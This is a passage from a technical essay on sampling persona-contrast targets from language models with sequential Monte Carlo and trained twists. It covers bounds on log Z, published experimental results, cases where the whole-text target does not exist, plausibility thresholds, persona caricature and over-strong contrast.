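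Zhao and colleagues train the network by contrast. They raise the twist on the beginnings of texts from the target and lower it on beginnings that the current twist favours. When the two sets of beginnings have the same distribution, the changes cancel and training stops. The hard part is getting texts from the target. If the trait is common enough, the program can generate texts from the base and keep those that have the trait. Otherwise it has to use the sampler and weight complete drafts by their true scores, but an untrained sampler may not produce any good drafts.

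Earlier methods also scored partial texts by their expected outcome. Yang and Klein's *FUDGE* trains its predictor on ordinary completions from the base. Mudgal and colleagues (2023) and Deng and Raffel (2023) trained similar predictors to minimise the squared difference from the final score. Zhao and colleagues show that all of these methods learn a twist. The earlier methods used their predictions without importance weights, so nothing corrected the text for errors in the predictor. Squared error could be a particular problem for persona contrast because $R^\lambda$ has no upper limit, so a few very large ratios could dominate training.

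### Measuring the distance to the target

The average weight of the drafts is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, the sum that normalises the target. It can be used to measure how closely a sampler approximates the target. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of the log of this estimate is a lower bound on $\log Z$. Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound by repeating the calculation with one draft replaced by a text known to come from the target. The difference between the bounds is at least as large as the sum of the KL divergences between sampler and target in the two directions.

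In the A/B example, $\log Z$ is 1.35. With one draft the bounds are 0.84 and 1.77, and their difference, 0.93, is exactly that sum. With two drafts the bounds are 1.06 and 1.57.

The upper bound requires an exact sample, which can be hard to get for a persona. Rejection sampling can supply one for the posterior target, because its score never exceeds one, but for the whole-text target it would need a known upper limit on $R$. With only the lower bound, we can tell that one sampler is doing better than another, but not how much room for improvement remains.

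Zhao and colleagues applied these bounds to three tasks. A 33-million-parameter model wrote toxic children's stories and, in a separate task, filled a 15-token gap before a given continuation. GPT-2 Medium wrote one-star product reviews. The table shows the KL divergence from the target to a single draft, in nats. The last row is distributional policy gradient, a fine-tuning method that trains the model itself to imitate the target.

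| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastively trained twist | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| *FUDGE* predictor | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |

By the exponential rule, a divergence of 1.07 requires about three drafts, and a divergence of 8.87 requires about 7,000. Filling a gap was by far the hardest task, even though the texts were only 15 tokens long. Its score depends entirely on the text that comes next, so each word has to prepare for text the model hasn't reached yet. Persona traits that need an opening are difficult for the same reason.

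On a stricter version of the toxicity task, which required a classifier's confidence to exceed 99%, sampling from the base model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts per success. Sampling with the twist came close to the target with orders of magnitude fewer drafts than sampling from the base model and resampling. Adding resampling to the twist made no visible difference, because the twist already used the information about the future to choose each token.

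### Better proposals since 2025

Training a twist is hardest when the target texts are ones the base model almost never writes. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, created such a case by raising a toxicity score to the tenth power, so that rejection sampling accepted only 0.06% of stories. They trained a twist, generated stories with it and fine-tuned the base model on those stories. They then trained a new twist for the fine-tuned model, adjusting the score to keep the target the same.

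The divergence from the target to a single draft fell from 7.97 nats to 7.03 after one round and 7.02 after two. By the exponential rule, this lowers the number of drafts needed from about 2,900 to about 1,100. Here too, average toxicity approached the target's level with far fewer drafts than matching the full distribution requires.

Dang and colleagues try to avoid training a neural twist. Like Weng and colleagues, they use a hidden Markov model that imitates the language model, but they combine it with an exact description of the required format. The combination shows which tokens can still lead to a valid text and how probable the valid completions are. On function calls, keyword-based writing and database queries, sampling with this information needed significantly fewer drafts to reach the target than blocking invalid tokens one at a time.

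A person can also design the score for partial texts. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the example of rewarding partial sentences that contain words typical of a required grammatical construction. Such a reward reduces the variance of the weights without changing the target. For the candid persona, a designer might reward openings that start to recheck an earlier answer. The weights would later remove the reward from drafts that never admitted the mistake.

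The choice between trial continuations and a trained network depends mostly on computation. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) found that averaging over more sampled completions improved results but increased running time proportionally, so it trained a network to predict the average in one pass. For personas, a network would be worth training only if an operator used the same pair of prompts many times. It would also have to work for every question a user might ask, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained their story twists for a single opening line.

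### Does a closer approximation improve the answers?

Chan and colleagues tested sequential Monte Carlo on ordinary tasks in March 2026. Besides their two-prompt experiment with GPT-2, they combined pairs of prompts on three newer models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 10 drafts and 100 problems per task. They measured the share of total weight on correct answers. The table compares the better single prompt with a whole-text product of the two prompts, the combination closest in form to persona contrast.

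| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1% → 41.2% | 13.6% → 15.8% | 26.2% → 28.5% |
| Writing database queries | 36.9% → 41.9% | 54.5% → 56.2% | 36.4% → 35.7% |
| Writing JSON to a schema | 86.1% → 88.9% | 95.9% → 95.5% | 87.8% → 87.1% |
| School maths | 73.6% → 78.1% | 84.8% → 77.2% | 15.4% → 33.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.3% → 54.5% | 73.3% → 72.8% | 77.2% → 75.3% |

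The product won in eight of 15 cases. These gains combine the benefit of using two prompts with the benefit of sampling from their product more accurately. Comparing the same product with and without reweighting separates the two. For Phi-4 on word sorting, the product scored 26.2% when sampled token by token and 28.5% with reweighting. More generally, accuracy for the product tended to rise over the first few drafts and was stable beyond ten.

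They also compared accuracy with the lower bound on $\log Z$. For rules that multiply the two probabilities or take the smaller one, runs with a higher bound mostly had higher accuracy. For rules that average the probabilities or take the larger one, the correlation was weak and mostly negative. This makes sense for the average, because sampling from it exactly gives the mean of the two prompts' accuracies. A closer approximation therefore helps only if the target is better than the output of the method that uses less compute.

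The lower bound levelled off at around 10 to 25 drafts. That could mean the sampler was close to the target, or that every run was missing the same rare texts. The lower bound alone is not enough to tell which.

When Chan and colleagues turned off resampling, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, so most of the improvement came from the weights. On the JSON task, Llama took 0.33 seconds per problem with a single prompt, 1.93 seconds with the per-token product and 4.62 seconds with ten reweighted drafts.

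These results may not apply to persona contrast. With the product of two prompts, no step can raise a draft's weight. Persona contrast with base $p_+$ has no such limit, so one draft can end up with nearly all the weight. The tasks also had answers that a program could check, and none involved open-ended writing or dialogue.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, found much less benefit from the same kind of correction. Their method has a model reason about a problem several times independently, then write one answer by multiplying the next-token probabilities it would assign after each line of reasoning. Rescaling at every step leaves out the usual normalisers. As a check, they restored these normalisers as weights on the drafts for a set of programming problems. They used Qwen3-8B with four lines of reasoning and eight drafts, and resampled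 whenever the effective sample size fell below four.

The program resampled 2.74 times per problem on average, so the weights did become uneven. But of the 62 problems where both versions produced usable code, the code was identical in 41, differed only in variable names or imports in 15, and used the same logic in the other six. The paper concluded that the per-token rule, which takes less compute, was good enough.

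The two studies used similar numbers of drafts, so the difference in results may instead come from when the model made its important choices. In the programming test, the model had already chosen an algorithm in its reasoning before the weighted text began. The remaining choices were mostly about names, comments and layout, and differences in these could still make the weights uneven. In Chan and colleagues' maths task, the weighted text included the reasoning itself. Another programming result fits this explanation. With 32 lines of reasoning in total, raising the sharpening strength from 4 to 32 left Qwen3-8B's accuracy between 34.3% and 34.9% at the longest output length. If a much sharper target barely changes the answers, sampling from it more accurately is unlikely to change them either.

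The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Finding no change of logic in 62 programs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so a side-by-side reading of them could easily miss an effect the size of the 2.3-percentage-point gain on word sorting.

For persona contrast, the benefit of reweighting probably depends on the trait in the same way. If a model plans its reply in a reasoning trace and the program weights only the reply, the weights may change little more than the wording. The decision to recheck an earlier answer would already have been made in the trace, so the program would have to weight the trace too.

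## When the whole-text target is itself the wrong goal

Weighting the reasoning trace as well as the reply would bring the output closer to the whole-text target, but this helps only if the target describes text that somebody wants. For some pairs of prompts, the target doesn't exist. When it does, it can favour texts that the wanted prompt would almost never produce, or texts that repeat a persona's stock phrases without its judgement.

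### When longer texts always weigh more

Suppose both personas end their text with probability 0.01 at each step, and otherwise choose between a plain word and a formal one. The wanted persona picks the plain word five times out of nine, and the unwanted persona four times out of nine. The ratio of the wanted persona's probability to the unwanted persona's is 1.25 for the plain word and 0.8 for the formal word. Averaged over the wanted persona's choices, the ratio is 1.05.

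With base $p_+$ and $\lambda = 1$, the weights on continuing tokens therefore sum to 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395. All texts of $n$ words together weigh $0.01 \times 1.0395^n$, which grows with $n$, so the total over all lengths is infinite:

$$Z = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} 0.01 \times 1.0395^{\,n} = \infty .$$

No constant can rescale these weights to sum to one. Chan and colleagues define their combined distributions only where the total is positive and finite, which persona contrast doesn't guarantee. The trade-off between evidence and drift has no optimum here either, because we can always do better with longer texts.

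In this example the total is finite only for strengths below about 0.31, and the target's texts get much longer well before that point.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Average length, per-token rule | Average length, whole-text target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 tokens | 100 tokens |
| 0.1 | 100 | 137 |
| 0.2 | 101 | 244 |
| 0.3 | 101 | about 2,400 |
| 1 | 105 | no distribution exists |

Capping the length makes the total finite, but most of the probability then goes to the longest texts. With a cap of 1,000 words and $\lambda = 1$, texts of more than 900 words get 98% of the probability. The wanted prompt produces a text in that range about once in 13,500 attempts.

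Reweighting many drafts doesn't help when there is no target to approach. At $\lambda = 1$ each step multiplies a draft's weight by 1.0495, so a 500-token draft has about 250 million times the weight of a 100-token one, and the program usually returns its longest draft. Adding drafts therefore only makes the answer longer, since the longest draft averages about 300 tokens with 10 drafts and about 780 with 1,000.

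Real replies have natural stopping points where the end marker is very likely, so the total may well be finite for short factual answers. The risk is probably greatest in stories and other open-ended writing.

One remedy is to draw a length from the wanted prompt and reweight only among texts of that length. In this example the per-token rule would then be exact, since every word has the same normaliser. But contrast could no longer strengthen a trait that shows in length, such as terseness.

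Another remedy is to score the average log-ratio per token, as Tan and colleagues do in their beam search, but this changes the target. At $\lambda = 1$, every text in the example would get a weight between 0.8 and 1.25, so the contrast would hardly matter. Multiplying the strength by 100 restores the contrast's effect on 100-token texts. But short texts reach extreme averages much more easily, so the preference for long texts becomes a preference for very short ones, and the average length falls to about eight tokens.

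### Rare texts and the plausibility threshold

Division can also give a high weight to a text that is improbable under both prompts. Suppose one text has probability $10^{-6}$ under the wanted prompt and $10^{-12}$ under the unwanted one, and another has probability $10^{-3}$ under both. At $\lambda = 1$ with base $p_+$, the first has weight $10^{-6} \times 10^{6} = 1$ and the second has weight $10^{-3} \times 1 = 0.001$. The first is therefore 1,000 times as likely as the second under the target, although the second is 1,000 times as likely as the first under the wanted prompt. Their weights would be equal at $\lambda = 0.5$.

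The result depends heavily on a tiny probability that is hard to check. If the model had assigned the first text a probability of $10^{-10}$ under the unwanted prompt instead of $10^{-12}$, the text's weight would be 100 times smaller.

Chang and colleagues saw contrast demote obvious answers in a similar way. In one of their examples, the clues in a question point to "Bees", but contrast ranks "Invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates can't fly. With personas, contrast could rank an odd remark that only the wanted character might make above a sensible one that both characters would make.

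The usual fix is Li and colleagues' cutoff, often called a plausibility threshold, which Mu and colleagues apply to system prompts. It drops any token, however high its ratio, whose probability under the wanted prompt is less than a tenth of the most probable token's.

However, a rare text can contain no rare tokens. If twenty tokens each have probability 0.5 under the wanted prompt and 0.25 under the unwanted one, all twenty pass the threshold, yet the whole text has a probability of about $10^{-6}$ under the wanted prompt and $10^{-12}$ under the unwanted one, the same figures as before. This is also the best reply to the objection about rare texts. Almost any particular long text is improbable, so a tiny probability doesn't mean the text is nonsense. If twenty ordinary words are each twice as likely under the wanted persona, a target that favors them may be correct.

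Mu and colleagues found that the cutoff brought modest gains, and they acknowledge that it "departs from the probabilistic interpretation" of the method. One token below the cutoff gives the whole text a weight of zero, however strong the evidence elsewhere. If the cutoff removes tokens that hold 5% of the probability under the wanted prompt at each step, only 0.6% of the 100-token texts sampled from that prompt would remain possible. Even at $\lambda = 0$, the program would no longer sample from $p_+$. In the two-word example, the cutoff would be 0.055 and would remove the end marker, so the text would never stop.

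Chang and colleagues also conclude that thresholds only partly solve the problem, because a strict one leaves too little variety. A threshold protects well against highly unusual tokens, but we can't use it to judge whether a high ratio is warranted for a text made of ordinary tokens.

### Personas that become caricatures

A high ratio may simply reflect how a model exaggerates a persona. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) turned answers from a 2020 survey of American voters into personas for simulated social media users. They wrote "You hate" a group into the persona if the respondent had rated that group 10 or less out of 100, and "You love" if the rating was 90 or more.

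The researchers then asked the simulated users to rate both parties. The gap between users' ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points wider than among the real respondents. Removing the love and hate statements brought the gap back to the survey's level. The simulated Democrats also all described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the simulated Republicans described Democrats the same way. These descriptions changed only when the researchers also removed the statement of party identity.

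The exaggeration also appeared in who followed whom. With full personas, almost no ties crossed party lines, compared with 21.5% in a real Twitter network of US legislators. Legislators are not ordinary users, so this is only a rough benchmark. No version of the personas matched all the human data, so matching one measure did not make the simulation realistic.

These simulated users ran on prompts alone, without contrast. The prompted model was already more partisan than the people it was supposed to represent, and contrasting its prompt with a neutral or opposing one would probably have made it more so. Dong and colleagues' tests showed the opposite problem. Most models given only a prompt to play a student who is bad at maths were still far too good at it. Models may underplay a lack of ability and overplay a political identity, so we need human data to know whether a persona needs strengthening.

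*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) found the same exaggeration in individual words and symbols. Models replied to political posts in place of 1,186 real users of X. Given a user's profile and 30 earlier posts, DeepSeek's larger model used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. Such symbols probably have large token ratios, since a partisan prompt makes them much more likely than a neutral one does, so contrast would add still more of them.

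More information about a user made the imitation more consistent and more extreme. When DeepSeek received only a Republican user's political leaning, about 45% of its replies leaned Republican. With the user's posts, the share rose to 95%. But for users the researchers had classed as neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that richer descriptions made personas less distinct from one another, both in the models' internal representations and in simulated behaviour. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), however, reports that more detailed and realistic profiles brought the distribution of personality scores closer to the human one, and attributes many known failures to profiles with too little detail.

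These findings can all be true because the studies measure different things: similarity to particular people, separation between personas, and the spread of scores across a population. Contrast, which amplifies the difference between two personas, could help if they have become too alike, but it will make things worse if each has already turned into a stereotype.

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines caricature in a way that shows why the ratio is vulnerable to it. A caricature must be identifiable, meaning that a classifier can tell it from the model's default response, and it must exaggerate, dwelling on what is typical of the persona at the expense of the topic. When GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it focused on identity, but when it wrote as an unspecified person, it kept to the subject. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature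 than specific ones. The sequence ratio measures identifiability almost by definition, and it does not penalize exaggeration.

### Pushing the ratio past its best point

The four answers about the melting point of iron were generated at increasing strengths. The judge accepts "Very hot" and "I don't know", but rejects the one in which a child says "I'm six!" and then gives the adult figure.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Average $\log R$ | "I'm six!" answer | Judge accepts |
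|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2.99 | 37% | 44% |
| 1 | 3.96 | 62% | 36% |
| 2 | 4.43 | 88% | 12% |

As contrast gets stronger, the average log-ratio keeps rising, but the share of acceptable answers peaks at a strength of about 0.55 and then falls. At low strength, contrast mostly replaces the plain adult answer. Once that answer is rare, more contrast mainly replaces "Very hot" with "I'm six!".

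*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies this pattern for any imperfect score used to reweight a base model. If the score is $\log R$, their ideal distribution is the whole-text target. They show that true quality peaks at a reweighting strength where the score and true quality are no longer correlated among the generated texts. Below that strength, texts with higher scores still tend to be better.

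They tested small reward models trained on preferences from a larger one, which served as the standard of true quality. In some runs they deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong. When they picked the highest-scoring of many responses, true quality could rise and then fall as the number of responses grew. Picking a response at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$ and a well-chosen $\lambda$, reached the peak without the later fall. When favoring higher scores always lowered true quality, the best $\lambda$ was 0.

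A score that is right for almost all responses can still lead to poor selections. In another test, the researchers made the score wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more drafts, the tuned strength gave about 10% higher true quality than always taking the top-scoring draft. These experiments used reward models rather than pairs of prompts, but a persona's stock phrases would also sit at the top of the scale, which a strong contrast favors.

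Mu and colleagues' results for contrasting system prompts are also consistent with a moderate contrast strength. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was given distracting examples of other tasks, its pass rate rose from 63.3% without contrast to 78.2% at $\lambda = 0.5$, and was 76.8% at $\lambda = 1$. On checkable instructions, the corresponding rates were 66.6%, 75.5% and 75.1%. The drops between $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$ are within the margin of error, so they show that the gains had levelled off but not that quality had begun to fall.

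### Is the per-token rule's error a useful restraint?

This suggests a defence of the per-token rule. In the two-word example, it produces texts of 105 tokens on average at $\lambda = 1$, where the whole-text target doesn't exist. With base $p_+$, it also undersamples texts that pass through places where the prompts differ most, and some of those texts will be caricatures. A program that corrects the error could lose this protection.

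But this protection is accidental, because it depends on where the evidence falls in the text, not on whether the text is good. In the earlier example of the candid persona, admissions of error appeared in 10% of replies under the rule, compared with 41% under the target, so the rule suppressed the behaviour the operator wanted. The rule also doesn't suppress a stock phrase that opens a text. Suppose the four answers about iron begin with four different tokens, and both personas finish each answer the same way. All the evidence is then in the first token, so the rule matches the target exactly and "I'm six!" still gets 62%.

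Lowering $\lambda$ is a better restraint because its effect is easier to predict and adjust. In the iron example, it raises the share of acceptable answers from 36% to 44%. Finding the right strength requires some texts scored by a person or a reliable judge, as does Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method. A lower strength also weakens useful and useless evidence alike, so it may be too low for some personas.

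The posterior target needs less tuning. With even prior odds, 40% of its answers about iron are acceptable. Its score can't exceed one, so its total is always finite. In the rare-text example, it gives the common text 500 times the weight of the rare one. It still favours "I'm six!", but much less strongly than the whole-text target does.

Only a judge of the trait itself can distinguish the stock phrase from the behaviour, but contrast can still help by finding candidates. At $\lambda = 0.55$ the judge accepts 44% of the answers instead of 26%, so an acceptable one takes about 2.3 attempts instead of 3.8. Importance weights can then restore the accepted answers to their natural proportions. A misleading ratio means more drafts, but it doesn't change what counts as a good answer.

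The judge can also be wrong. But if it mistakenly accepted "I'm six!", that answer would make up only 28% of answers, less than half its share under the whole-text target, because the judged target never raises the probability of one accepted text relative to another.
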